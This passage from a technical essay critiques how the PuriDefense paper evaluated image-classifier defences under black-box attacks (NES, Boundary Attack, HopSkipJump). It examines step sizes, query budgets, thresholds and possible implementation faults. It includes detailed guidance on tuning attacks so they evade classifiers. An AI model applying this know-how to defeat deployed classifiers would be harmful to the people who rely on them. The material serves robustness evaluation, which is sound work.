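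Most values would move much less than 0.0125, because the signs are nearly random and successive steps largely cancel out. After 25 steps, a value would typically be 0.0005 × √25 = 0.0025 from where it started, about a sixth of the limit. The net progress in the right direction is about 2% of 0.0125, or 0.00025. A white-box attacker could achieve as much by moving every value the right way by one sixteenth of a level on the 0-to-255 scale.

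On CIFAR-10, the step size was 0.01 and the limit was 8/255, or 0.0314. A pixel value can reach the limit in four steps, which take 400 queries and leave 21 steps for correcting earlier mistakes. On average, each CIFAR-10 step moves a pixel value a net 0.0014 in the correct direction, while each ImageNet step moves it 0.00001. This 140-fold difference combines a factor of seven from the image size with a factor of twenty from the step size, which was the only one of the two that was chosen.

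A larger step would have helped on ImageNet, up to a point. With η = 0.002, the typical distance after 25 steps would be 0.01, still within the limit, and the net progress would be about four times greater. But if η were 2ε or more, each value would jump from one edge of its allowed range to the other whenever its estimated sign changed. The final image would then depend only on the last estimate, and the net progress would fall back to about 2% of 0.0157, or 0.0003, so the best step is somewhere in between.

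These figures are based on the assumption that the gradient changes little during the attack. This is reasonable because Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry measured a cosine of about 0.9 between the true gradients at successive steps of NES on ImageNet.

The weaker attack also hides differences between the defences. On CIFAR-10, NES left PuriDefense with 81.8% accuracy, DISCO with 34.7% and spatial smoothing with 7.6%, a range of 74 points. On ImageNet, their accuracies were within 3.5 points of each other. The largest measurable gain for PuriDefense was 72.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 points on ImageNet.

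### How certain this explanation is

The explanation is inferred from the reported settings. Guo and colleagues wrote their own version of NES within Foolbox, a library of attacks, and list only its step size and number of points. The calculation assumes that they used signed steps, as Ilyas and colleagues did. However, the general formula for gradient attacks in Guo and colleagues' appendix subtracts the estimated gradient itself, not its sign. If their NES did the same, the distance moved depended on the size of the gradient, and 0.0125 was not an upper limit.

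The number of queries per estimate is also uncertain. The same appendix has a one-sided estimator, which compares each perturbed image with the unperturbed one and so needs about one query per probe. Opposite pairs may double that number. The original NES paper is ambiguous because Ilyas and colleagues count n points as n/2 pairs in the text but submit 2n images for n samples in the pseudocode. If Guo and colleagues' 100 points were 100 pairs, each estimate used 200 queries, so the attack could take only 12 steps and move a value by at most 0.006. If they were 50 pairs, it could take 25 steps, but with a cosine of 0.018 instead of 0.026.

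The drop in accuracy after only 200 queries fits this explanation badly. The undefended ResNet-50 fell from 76.5% to 72.9%, a loss of 72 of the 2,000 images. Two signed steps can't move any value by more than 0.001, a quarter of a pixel level, and nearly half of those moves would be in the wrong direction. That seems too small a change to make the model misclassify another 72 images. The attack may have started from a random point within the limit, as PGD often does, or used unsigned steps. Or the model's clean accuracy on these images may have been below 76.5%, in which case NES did even less damage than the table suggests.

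The comparison with CIFAR-10 does not isolate the effect of step size, because the two tests also differ in the network, the number of classes and the threshold. Rerunning the ImageNet attack with a step of about 0.003 and everything else unchanged would show how much the step size matters.

### What NES achieved in other papers

In the original NES experiment, Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 78% clean accuracy, and tried to make it classify each of 1,000 images as a randomly chosen target class. This is harder than making it choose any wrong class, but they made the task much easier by allowing a change of 0.05 per value, more than three times the PuriDefense limit, and up to a million queries per image. They succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries.

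*Prior Convictions* is closer to the PuriDefense test, because its attacks were untargeted and one of its classifiers was a ResNet-50. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry capped the attack at 10,000 queries. They chose the NES settings by grid search on Inception-v3 and used them on the other two classifiers without retuning. They state ε = 0.05 for the test with random signs and probably used it for the full attacks too, although they don't repeat it beside those results.

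| Source | Classifier | Goal | ε | Step size | Query cap | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | Inception-v3 | Targeted | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 99.2% |
| Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry | Inception-v3 | Untargeted | 0.05 (probably) | 0.01 | 10,000 | 77.8% |
| Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 0.05 (probably) | 0.01 | 10,000 | 89.6% |
| Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry | VGG16 | Untargeted | 0.05 (probably) | 0.01 | 10,000 | 89.5% |
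| Guo and colleagues | WideResNet (CIFAR-10) | Untargeted | 0.031 | 0.01 | 2,500 | 87.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 0.016 | 0.0005 | 2,500 | 20.0% |

The last two success rates come from the accuracies in the PuriDefense paper. The step is a fifth of the limit in the first four rows, about a third in the CIFAR-10 row, and about a thirtieth in the last row. A fifth of the last row's limit, 4/255, would be about 0.003.

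The lower query cap explains part of the 20% success rate, but perhaps not the largest part. In *Prior Convictions*, NES's successful attacks on ResNet-50 took 1,397 queries on average. At least 44% of them must have taken fewer than 2,500 queries, or the average would have been higher. With a cap of 2,500, NES would therefore still have broken at least 39% of the images, about twice the PuriDefense figure.

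The perturbation threshold, ε, matters more than the step size. *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (2021) compares NES with two other search methods on a ResNet-50. With a cap of 10,000 queries, NES succeeded on 35.7% of images at ε = 0.01, 71.0% at 0.03 and 98.9% at 0.09. At 0.03, it succeeded on more than half the images within 700 queries. PuriDefense's limit of 0.0157 is closer to 0.01, where NES failed on most images even with four times PuriDefense's query budget.

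A well-chosen step size would therefore probably raise the success rate above 20%, but 2,500 queries are unlikely to be enough for NES to break nearly every image at 4/255.

The classifier also matters. With identical settings, NES failed on 22.2% of images for Inception-v3 and 10.4% for ResNet-50. Inception-v3's inputs are larger (268,203 values instead of 150,528), which lowers the cosine by a quarter. But input size can't fully explain differences between classifiers, because VGG16 takes inputs of the same size as ResNet-50 and needed only about half as many queries (764 on average).

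### Reporting and tuning the attack

A step size of 0.0005 means little unless the paper also states the pixel scale, the threshold and whether the steps are signed. Researchers using NES should also report the loss, σ, the number of probes, whether the probes come in opposite pairs, the queries spent on each estimate, the starting point and any rounding of the submitted images. Rounding to whole levels on the 0-to-255 scale would erase most of the changes made by a probe with σ = 0.001.

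An attacker can use momentum to combine each gradient estimate with earlier ones, which averages out some of the noise. If the gradient hardly changes, an average of ten estimates is as accurate as one estimate made with ten times as many probes, so its cosine with the true gradient roughly triples. Ilyas and colleagues mention momentum in their text but leave it out of the formula for the step, so someone who follows only the formula will build a different attack.

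Software defaults don't settle these choices. The NES code that Huawei (2019) published defaults to 96 samples per estimate, momentum of 0.9, a step of 0.01 and a cap of 500,000 queries. A researcher who lowers only the cap, to 2,500, is running the attack with settings that weren't chosen for that budget.

Reproducing a known result before tuning is a useful check on the code. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues provide their original code for *limited blackbox attacks*, with scripts for rerunning the attacks on Inception-v3. The untargeted ResNet-50 test in *Prior Convictions* takes less compute because it stops at 10,000 queries. It should succeed on about nine images in ten.

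The next check compares the NES estimate with the undefended model's true gradient, which the researcher can calculate from the model's parameters even though the simulated attacker can't. On a few dozen images, the average cosine between the two should be close to √(n/d), where n counts pairs if the probes come in pairs. If it is near zero instead, the cause may be a coding error, or a σ so small that rounding hides the difference between the two scores. If it is close to the predicted value, the estimator works, and any remaining weakness must come from the step, the momentum or the budget.

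The researcher can then tune the attack on a few hundred images kept apart from the final test set, holding the threshold and query budget fixed and varying the step from about ε/30 to ε. For ε = 4/255, this means steps of roughly 0.0005, 0.0015, 0.003, 0.008 and 0.016. The researcher should test the whole range with several numbers of probes, such as 20, 50 and 100, and with and without momentum, because the best step depends on both. The best setting is the one that leaves the undefended model with the lowest accuracy. If its step is the largest or smallest tried, the range was too narrow.

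A plot of the undefended model's accuracy against queries shows what limits the tuned attack. If accuracy is still falling when the budget runs out, more queries would help. If it levelled off long before, the step or the loss is more likely to be the problem. If accuracy stays high under every setting, NES is too weak for that budget and threshold, and the defence needs testing with a stronger attack, such as Square Attack, which Guo and colleagues already had.

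## Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump at 2,500 queries

NES searches for a mislabelled image within the permitted distance of the original. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump instead start from a heavily changed image that the model already mislabels, then shrink the change while keeping the label wrong. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* and wrote that it "inverts the logic of essentially all previous adversarial attacks".

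If NES runs out of queries before it succeeds, it leaves an image that is close enough to the original but that the model still classifies correctly. A failed Boundary Attack leaves a misclassified image that is too far from the original. Both count as failed attacks, so both add to the model's robust accuracy. If the limit is an ℓ2 distance of 5.0, an attack that has reduced the distance from 100 to 5.1 counts as a failure, just like one still at 100.

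Decision-based attackers see only labels, which are informative only near a boundary between classes. The easiest way to find a boundary is to distort the image until its label changes, so these attacks start far from the original image.

### How Boundary Attack works

In Brendel and colleagues' version, the untargeted attack runs as follows, where D is the current ℓ2 distance from the original image and a and b are small fractions.

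1. Give every pixel value a random level from 0 to 255. If the model happens to return the original label, draw again.
2. Add a random Gaussian pattern of length aD, then adjust the result so that its distance from the original is still D. This is the orthogonal step, which moves the image sideways.
3. Move the image towards the original by bD.
4. Submit the new image. If its label is still wrong, keep it. Otherwise go back to the previous one.
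5. Repeat from step 2 until b is almost zero or the budget has run out.

The attacker adjusts a and b during the run. Close up, the boundary is almost flat, so about half of all sideways steps from a point on it should land on the mislabelled side. To check this, the attacker also submits images after the sideways step alone. If far fewer than half keep a wrong label, the steps are too long for the boundary to look flat, and the attacker reduces a. If about half or more do, the attacker increases a. Likewise, the attacker reduces b when too few of the moves towards the original succeed and increases it when too many do.

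Progress is slow because the sideways steps are random. On an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, a random direction has a typical cosine of 1/√150,528, or about 1/388, with the direction straight away from the boundary. A sideways step of 1% of D therefore changes the picture's distance from the boundary by only about 0.0026% of D. A move straight back towards the boundary can be no longer than that distance, or the original label returns.

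Given enough queries, the attack finds very small perturbations. Brendel and colleagues report a median squared change of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel value over 250 images on a ResNet-50. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as the size of the figure suggests, that is an ℓ2 distance of about 0.12, or one fortieth of the limit in the PuriDefense test. The Carlini & Wagner attack, which uses the gradient, reached about 0.18 on the same network.

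Boundary Attack needed an average of about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, measured over 20 images. A budget of 2,500 is about 0.2% of that. The comparison is a little unfair, because an attacker can stop as soon as the altered image is within the allowed distance of the original. Brendel and colleagues similarly note that the attack needs far fewer steps if the change only has to be imperceptible. Judging the PuriDefense result requires knowing how close to the original image the attack typically gets in 2,500 queries.

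### How HopSkipJump works

In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) aim to reduce the number of queries. They point out that Boundary Attack wastes information by discarding every trial that returns the original label. HopSkipJump submits a batch of trial images and uses every returned label, whether or not it is the original, to estimate a gradient.

They find a starting point by mixing the original picture with random noise and increasing the share of noise until the label changes. Each iteration t then has three stages.

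The first is a binary search for the boundary. In the ℓ2 version, the attacker submits the image halfway between the original and the current mislabelled image. If the model mislabels the halfway image, it replaces the current mislabelled image. Otherwise, the search continues between the halfway image and the mislabelled one. The ℓ∞ version clips each pixel value in the mislabelled image to within c of its original value, and uses binary search to find the smallest c that keeps the label wrong.

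Next, the attacker estimates the gradient from labels alone. From the boundary image x, they submit n = 100√t nearby images x + ruᵢ, where each uᵢ is a random direction of length 1 and r is a very small distance. They record φᵢ = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, and calculate

ĝ = 1/(n − 1) × the sum over i of (φᵢ − φ̄)uᵢ,

where φ̄ is the average of the n answers. Directions that lead further into the mislabelled region tend to return +1, so the sum points roughly that way. Subtracting the average helps when x is not exactly on the boundary. If 90 of 100 probes return a wrong label, the ten exceptions contain most of the information, and the subtraction gives each of them nine times the weight of the others.

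In the last stage, the attacker moves the image along ĝ, or along the signs of its values in the ℓ∞ version, by the current distance divided by √t. If this brings back the original label, they halve the step until the label is wrong again. The image is now deeper in the mislabelled region but often further from the original, and the next binary search brings it closer.

As with NES, the gradient estimate is poor on large images. Li and colleagues' formula in *QEBA* gives a cosine similarity of about 0.03 to 0.045 between the estimated and true gradients with 300 probes on ImageNet.

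### How many iterations fit in the budget

The batches grow, so T iterations take more than 100T queries. The gradient estimates alone take 100(√1 + √2 + … + √T) queries, which is 1,931 for nine iterations, 2,247 for ten and 2,579 for eleven. The binary search adds to this. In the ℓ∞ version, Chen and colleagues continue it until the interval has shrunk to 1/d² of its original size, where d is the number of pixel values. This takes 35 halvings on ImageNet, at one query each. The gradient step usually takes one or two more queries.

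The table shows how many full iterations fit in various query budgets on ImageNet. The lower figure allows 37 queries per iteration for the binary search and the step, while the higher one counts only the gradient estimates. Neither includes the queries for finding a starting point.

| Query budget | Full iterations | Probes in the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 4–5 | 200–224 |
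| 2,500 | 9–10 | 300–316 |
| 5,000 | 15–17 | 387–412 |
| 20,000 | 41–44 | 640–663 |

HopSkipJump can estimate the gradient once with 200 queries and nine or ten times with 2,500. Chen and colleagues ran their attacks to 25,000 queries and found that HopSkipJump had still not converged on ImageNet.

An attacker could use smaller batches to fit in more iterations. The nbviewer copy of the example notebook for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library of attacks, starts with ten probes instead of 100. At that setting, 2,500 queries would allow about 33 iterations, but each gradient estimate would have a cosine about a third as large at the same stage. Guo and colleagues started with 100 probes, as Chen and colleagues did.

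### Distances measured on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues tested both attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, using 100 correctly classified ImageNet images from ten classes. The table gives their median distances for untargeted attacks alongside the PuriDefense limits.

| Attack | Norm | PuriDefense limit | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | ℓ2 | 5.0 | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
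| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 5.0 | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary | ℓ∞ | 0.0157 | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 0.0157 | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |

Guo and colleagues ran the combinations in the first and last rows. For Boundary Attack, the median ℓ2 distance fell by only 13% between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, so at 2,500 it was probably about 35, seven times the limit of 5.0. A distance of 35 spread evenly over the picture changes each pixel value by about 23 levels out of 255, compared with about three at the limit. The median was well below the limit by 20,000 queries. If it shrank at a constant percentage rate after 5,000 queries, it fell below the limit at about 16,000.

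At 1,000 queries, Boundary Attack may have barely moved from its starting point. Random noise differs from a typical photograph by roughly 0.4 per pixel value, so a photograph mixed with 25% noise is about 39 from the original in the ℓ2 norm and nearly 0.25 in the ℓ∞ norm. The median distances at 1,000 queries, 36.86 and 0.262, are close to these.

HopSkipJump is much faster than Boundary Attack, but its median ℓ∞ distance at 2,500 queries was probably about 0.03, about twice the limit of 0.0157. At 5,000 queries, it was still slightly above the limit.

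If the median distance is above the limit, more than half of the attacks fail. The undefended ResNet-50 in the PuriDefense test had a clean accuracy of 76.5%, so its accuracy under either attack should have stayed above about 38%. It was 64.9% under Boundary Attack and 66.0% under HopSkipJump. Anyone who had looked up these medians beforehand could have predicted that the undefended model would score high, but not exactly how high. With 20,000 queries, both medians would have been below the limit and both accuracies probably below 38%.

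The choice of norm also mattered. In the ℓ2 norm, HopSkipJump's median distance at 2,500 queries was probably between 4 and 6, close to the limit of 5.0 that Guo and colleagues set for Boundary Attack. Running HopSkipJump in that norm would probably have broken about half the images with the same number of queries. Some later decision-based attacks are faster still, and *ADBA* (2024) reports that its method outperforms four leading attacks on six ImageNet models.

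Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) warn in *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks, that some comparisons between papers are invalid because the attackers worked under different constraints. Here the attacks, the dataset and the type of network match, and the table gives distances, which a reader can compare with any limit in the same norm. But 100 pictures from ten classes are a small sample, and the two groups may have used different versions of ResNet-50. These factors could easily explain a gap between 0.03 and 0.025, but are unlikely to explain one between 35 and 5.

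### CIFAR-10, where the budget is not the explanation

On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues attacked an undefended WideResNet with 94.8% clean accuracy, using 1,000 test images. The perturbation limits were 1.0 in the ℓ2 norm for Boundary Attack and 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for HopSkipJump.

| Attack | Accuracy after 200 queries | Accuracy after 2,500 queries | Success rate at 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 88.4% | 60.0% | 36.7% |
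| HopSkipJump | 72.0% | 72.6% | 23.4% |

The Boundary Attack result is roughly as expected. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, Chen and colleagues measured a median ℓ2 distance of 2.78 at 1,000 queries and 2.34 at 5,000. Both are above 1.0, so the attack should fail on more than half of the images, as it did.

HopSkipJump should have done far better. Chen and colleagues report that with 1,000 queries it changed the label within 8/255 for about 70% of images. The WideResNet's accuracy should therefore have fallen to about 28% (94.8% × 0.3) after 1,000 queries and further after 2,500. Its accuracy of 72.6% is 44 points above that 28%, or about 440 images.

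HopSkipJump's lack of progress is just as strange. It succeeded on about 24% of the correctly classified images after 200 queries, and 2,300 more queries per image did not increase that share. The model even classified six more images correctly at 2,500 queries than at 200. Separate runs with different random numbers could produce a difference that small, but nine or ten iterations should succeed on far more images than one.

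Under HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, none of the seven models in the table lost more than 1.9 points of accuracy between 200 and 2,500 queries, and four gained. Two of these, the undefended model and DISCO, always give the same answer to the same image, so randomness in a defence can't fully explain the results. Boundary Attack did make progress on the same undefended model, and NES reduced its accuracy to 11.9%. The problem therefore seems to lie in how HopSkipJump was run or scored, not in the dataset or the classifier.

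### Possible causes

Guo and colleagues ran both attacks with the Foolbox library and list two settings for HopSkipJump, 100 probes and a "step control factor" of 1. They don't give the norm option, the number of iterations, the starting method or how they counted queries.

A difference between the classifiers is one of the less likely explanations. Chen and colleagues used a 20-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet, while Guo and colleagues used a WideResNet. Chen and colleagues' two networks gave similar results, with median ℓ∞ distances of 0.023 and 0.017 at 1,000 queries. Square Attack cut the WideResNet's accuracy to 0.9% at the same limit, so there were plenty of adversarial images for another attack to find.

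Failed starts could explain the flat result. HopSkipJump needs a misclassified image to start from. If the program finds none, the attack cannot run, and the original image counts as correctly classified whether the budget is 200 or 2,500 queries. But Boundary Attack also needs a misclassified starting image, and it succeeded on 36.7% of the correctly classified images. If both attacks started the same way, failed starts cannot explain why HopSkipJump did worse.

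According to the Foolbox 3 documentation, Boundary Attack by default looks for a starting point by mixing the picture with noise. It tries up to 1,000 random noise patterns and moves from the picture to the noise in 1,000 small steps. If the label first changes at 25% noise, the search takes about 250 queries, more than the entire smaller budget of 200. Whether those queries count towards the budget therefore matters a great deal at 200 and somewhat at 2,500. The same page lists HopSkipJump without its settings. According to Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks* page, mixing with noise is also a default start in Foolbox 2, and users can supply their own starting image.

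The query count is easy to get wrong because these programs usually take a number of iterations, not queries. The Foolbox 2 page lists separate settings for the number of iterations and the number of trials in each one. In the original HopSkipJump code, "maxnumevals" limits the probes in a single gradient estimate, not the total, according to the instructions copied on Ecosyste.ms. If someone raised it from 200 to 2,500 but left the number of iterations alone, the two attacks would be nearly the same until the fifth iteration, when the batches grow beyond 200. If both runs had only a few iterations, their accuracies would differ only by chance, whatever budgets the table stated. This would fit the flat CIFAR-10 result better than most of the other explanations, but nothing in the paper shows that it happened.

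Default settings can also hide a query budget that is too small. Guo and colleagues use the Foolbox defaults for Boundary Attack's four step settings: an initial size of 0.01 for both steps, an adjustment factor of 1.5, and a stopping size of 10⁻⁷. The default number of steps is 25,000, ten times their query budget. For HopSkipJump, heart-library, which extends ART, defaults to 50 iterations, starting with a batch of 100 probes (*Source code for heart_library.attacks.evasion.hop_skip_jump*). If the batch size grows with the square root of the iteration number, the gradient estimates in a full default run take about 24,000 queries. Stopping that run at 2,500 queries completes only the first fifth of the iterations.

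The norm can also be wrong without the user noticing. The default in heart-library is ℓ2, so a user who wants ℓ∞ has to select it. A Foolbox 2 user reported on GitHub that HopSkipJump kept using ℓ2 after they had requested ℓ∞, and a reply traced this to a bug in the attack. Guo and colleagues cite Foolbox 3, which may not have the bug.

An attack that minimises the ℓ2 distance spreads the change unevenly, so the largest change to any one value is usually several times the typical one. Many adversarial images that are close to the originals in ℓ2 will therefore fail if a researcher applies an ℓ∞ limit. On CIFAR-10, the median ℓ2 distance of 0.56 after 1,000 queries corresponds to a typical change of 0.01 per value, and a largest change three or four times that would be over the limit. But by 5,000 queries the median had fallen to 0.21, a typical change of less than 0.004, so the attack should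 still have succeeded on more images at 2,500 queries than at 200. Using the wrong norm could explain a low success rate, but not one that stayed the same as the number of queries rose.

Rounding errors are possible too, because the probes are extremely small. Chen and colleagues give two formulas for the probe length r. The first divides the ℓ2 distance from the original by d, and the second divides the distance in whichever norm the attack uses by d. For ℓ∞ attacks the two can differ by a factor of up to √d. With the second formula and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.057 on ImageNet, a probe changes each pixel value by about 10⁻⁹. Networks normally calculate in single precision, where neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so most of the probe would be lost to rounding when added to the image. On CIFAR-10 at a similar distance, a probe would change each value by about five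 times that gap, so rounding is a weaker explanation for the CIFAR-10 results, which are the ones that need explaining. Chen and colleagues' own attack also worked on both datasets, so rounding can't make the attack fail in every version of the code.

The program may also have returned the wrong image at the end of a run. An iteration of HopSkipJump can end further from the original image than it began, because a poor gradient estimate can lead to a worse point on the boundary, and the published algorithm returns the last image rather than the closest mislabelled one it found. The risk is greater if a query limit interrupts the attack mid-iteration, after the step but before the next binary search. The step can double the image's distance from the original in the first iteration, and increase it by about 30% in the tenth. A program that scored that image, or discarded the interrupted run,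 would miss adversarial images the attack had already found. This could produce rises in accuracy like those in four of the seven models. Keeping track of the closest mislabelled image at every query would avoid the problem.

The results for the two attacks could even be mislabelled. In a table that classifies the five attacks, Guo and colleagues list Boundary Attack as a gradient-estimation method and HopSkipJump as random search, which is the wrong way round, although their main text describes both correctly. If the CIFAR-10 results were also swapped, the column where accuracy falls with more queries would belong to HopSkipJump and the flat one to Boundary Attack, which would match the speeds that Chen and colleagues measured. Even then, HopSkipJump would have left the undefended model with 60.0% accuracy, more than twice the expected 28%.

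### What this means for the ImageNet result

Whatever went wrong on CIFAR-10 may also have affected ImageNet. The query budget is enough to explain why HopSkipJump failed on more than half of the ImageNet pictures, but its success rate was only 13.7%, up from 10.7% at 200 queries, which is a small gain for eight or nine extra iterations. The undefended ResNet-50's 66.0% accuracy could therefore be due to the budget alone, or to both the budget and a fault in the attack. If there was a fault, raising the budget to 20,000 queries might not have helped much.

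HopSkipJump also has a particular difficulty with random defences such as PuriDefense, because their answers vary near the boundary and one misleading answer can send the binary search in the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues found that this made their attack unstable on region-based classification, a defence that takes a majority vote over random points around the image. They loosened the search's stopping threshold to 0.01, which needs only about seven halvings. With that change and 2,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 82% of handwritten-digit images at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. Guo and colleagues' listed settings don't show whether they made a similar change for the random defences in their table.

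Reporting distances would have made this easier to see. Brendel and colleagues tested defensive distillation, a defence that hides the gradient, by comparing how large a change Boundary Attack needed with and without it. On CIFAR-10, the median squared change per pixel value was 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ for the ordinary network and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ for the distilled one, so the defence increased the distance needed (the square root) by about half. It made even less difference on handwritten digits. Comparing distances can show a small benefit that a success rate at a single distance limit would miss, and it also shows how close the attack got to the original images on the undefended model.

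If Guo and colleagues had reported the undefended ResNet-50's median distance under Boundary Attack, and it was anywhere near 35, readers would have seen that the attack was far from reaching the limit of 5.0. For HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, recording the smallest distance after each iteration would narrow down the cause. A median near 0.02 after 1,000 queries would mean that the attack worked and the scoring was wrong. A distance that stopped falling after the first iteration would suggest a problem with the gradient estimate or the binary search, and a record that ended after two or three iterations would suggest a problem with the query count.

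## Choosing and reporting the query budget and the success threshold

Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump failed on most ImageNet pictures in the PuriDefense test largely because of the query budget and success threshold that Guo and colleagues chose. Let R_A(f; Q, ε) be the accuracy of model f under attack A with Q queries per image and a limit of ε on the change to each image. A cell in a results table gives this accuracy for one pair (Q, ε). This accuracy equals clean accuracy when Q or ε is zero. It falls as Q grows, provided the attack keeps the best image it has found, and as ε grows, because every image within a small limit is also within a larger one.

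Each model's accuracy under attack therefore forms a surface that slopes down from its clean accuracy. Two models can have the same accuracy at one combination of query budget and success threshold but very different accuracies at another.

### Curves instead of single cells

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) plots accuracy against ε and, separately, against the number of queries or iterations, for 16 models and 15 attacks. It also gives single values for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and the table below shows some of these in per cent.

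PGD training and TRADES are two forms of adversarial training, and ADP combines three networks trained to make varied predictions. FGSM alters the image in one gradient step, while BIM takes several smaller steps. In the transferred attack, the attacker makes the images using a different network and sends only the finished ones to the target, so the search uses no queries.

| Attack | Undefended | PGD training | TRADES | ADP |
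|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 87.3 | 84.9 | 94.1 |
| FGSM, transferred | 72.9 | 71.3 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
| FGSM | 21.6 | 56.0 | 60.9 | 56.0 |
| BIM | 0.0 | 48.3 | 56.8 | 12.2 |
| NES, up to 20,000 queries | 0.0 | 65.5 | 66.7 | 12.1 |

Under the transferred attack, the undefended network scores higher than the one with PGD training, but under NES it scores 65.5 points lower. The FGSM result is more worrying, because FGSM greatly reduces the undefended network's accuracy and yet ADP still scores level with PGD training. Under BIM, the two defences differ by 36 points. A curve of accuracy against iterations would show whether two models that tie after one step still tie after more.

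Curves can also cross. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES was more accurate than PGD training under white-box attacks at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. Both values are above 8/255 (about 0.031), the limit used to train the two models, so the reversal may not matter much in practice. But a paper that reported accuracy at only one of these values would suggest the wrong ranking at the other.

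The undefended model's curve helps readers decide which part of the plot to look at. Near ε = 0, the gap between the models is mostly the difference in clean accuracy. Both models fail at a very large ε because the attacker can replace the whole image. The useful part lies between these extremes, but in the PuriDefense test, HopSkipJump did too little damage to the undefended ResNet-50 at either budget to reach it.

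Full curves need not take much more computing. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump shrink the perturbation as they run, so a log of the smallest distance reached after each query gives the accuracy for every ε and every smaller budget. NES searches within a fixed limit, so Dong and colleagues had to repeat it with different limits to find the smallest one at which it succeeded on each image. For accuracy against queries, one long run is enough if the program records when the attack first succeeded on each image. Using a long run to estimate accuracy at small budgets may understate the threat, though, because an attacker who expected only 200 queries would probably take larger steps.

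### Where the usual values come from

Researchers developing black-box attacks and those running white-box benchmarks have used different ℓ∞ thresholds for the same images. Ilyas and colleagues used 0.05 for NES in 2018, and later researchers had a reason to keep it if they wanted to compare an attack with NES. The RobustBench threshold of 4/255 is less than a third of that, but it is ample for an attacker who has the gradient. The table gives the thresholds used in several ImageNet tests and their equivalents on the 0-to-255 scale.

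| Test | Limit | Levels | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, NES | 0.05 | 12.75 | 1,000,000 |
| *Prior Convictions* | 0.05 (probably) | 12.75 | 10,000 |
| Dong and colleagues, score-based attacks | 16/255 | 16 | 20,000 |
| RobustBench | 4/255 | 4 | Includes attacks with gradient access |
| PuriDefense | 4/255 | 4 | 200 and 2,500 |

The ℓ2 limit of 5.0 in the PuriDefense test is close to the 4.0 that Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry call typical. The same ℓ2 limit allows a larger change per value on a smaller image. Spread evenly, a change of length 5.0 moves each value by about 3 levels on a 224 by 224 image but by 23 on a CIFAR-10 image. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem on ImageNet by dividing the length by √d, where d is the number of values in the image. Their limit of √0.001 allows a typical change of eight levels whatever the image size. On a 224 by 224 image,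 this is an ordinary ℓ2 length of about 12.3.

Query budgets have shrunk as attacks have come to need fewer queries. In 2019, Moon and colleagues wrote that attacks using only labels typically needed up to a million queries per image, which made them hard to apply in practice. Later attacks need a few thousand or fewer. A budget that suits a recent attack can be far too small for one from 2017, such as Boundary Attack.

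Prices may also have influenced which query budgets seemed reasonable. Ilyas and colleagues reported that Clarifai, a company selling image recognition, gave customers 2,500 free predictions from its explicit-image detector and then charged at least $2.40 per thousand. The PuriDefense paper also uses a budget of 2,500 queries, though this may be a coincidence.

### A strict threshold with a small budget

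A rough calculation shows how the threshold and the budget interact for an attack like NES. Suppose the attacker spends everything on n random probes around the original picture, averages them into one gradient estimate, and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the estimated direction. Let ε₀ be the change per value that would be enough if every direction were right. If the gradient is constant and its values are all the same size, the attacker makes about 0.8√(n/d) of the progress of a perfect step. The attack therefore succeeds when 0.8√(n/d) × ε is at least ε₀, which means

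n ≥ 1.57 × d × (ε₀/ε)².

Halving the threshold quadruples the number of probes needed. Suppose a white-box attacker could break a 224 by 224 image by changing every pixel value by half a level (ε₀ ≈ 0.002). A black-box attacker would need about 380 probes at ε = 0.05 but about 3,800 at ε = 4/255. The image is equally robust in both cases, and a white-box attacker would break it easily at either threshold.

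Reducing the perturbation bound from 0.05 to 4/255 means an attack needs about ten times as many queries. The PuriDefense test also allowed only 2,500 queries, a quarter of the cap in *Prior Convictions*. At that rate, 2,500 queries at 4/255 are equivalent to about 250 at 0.05, or one fortieth of the *Prior Convictions* cap. Successful NES attacks on a ResNet-50 in *Prior Convictions* took 1,397 queries on average, so undefended classifiers should survive most attacks limited to 250.

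The factor of ten is only a guide, because real attacks take many steps and their gradients change along the way. The factor is smaller for HopSkipJump. Chen and colleagues found that its median ℓ∞ distance on ImageNet fell by a factor of 3.4 when the budget rose from 1,000 to 5,000 queries. On that basis, 2,500 queries at 4/255 are roughly equivalent to 500 at 0.05.

A faster attack can succeed within both limits, as Square Attack did in the PuriDefense test. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports results for RayS, an attack that needs only labels and changes the direction of the perturbation one rectangular block at a time. On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, RayS reached a median distance of 8/255 in 328 queries, while HopSkipJump needed 3,591. But RayS is poor at finding very small perturbations, so it may not do well at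 4/255.

### What counts as a query

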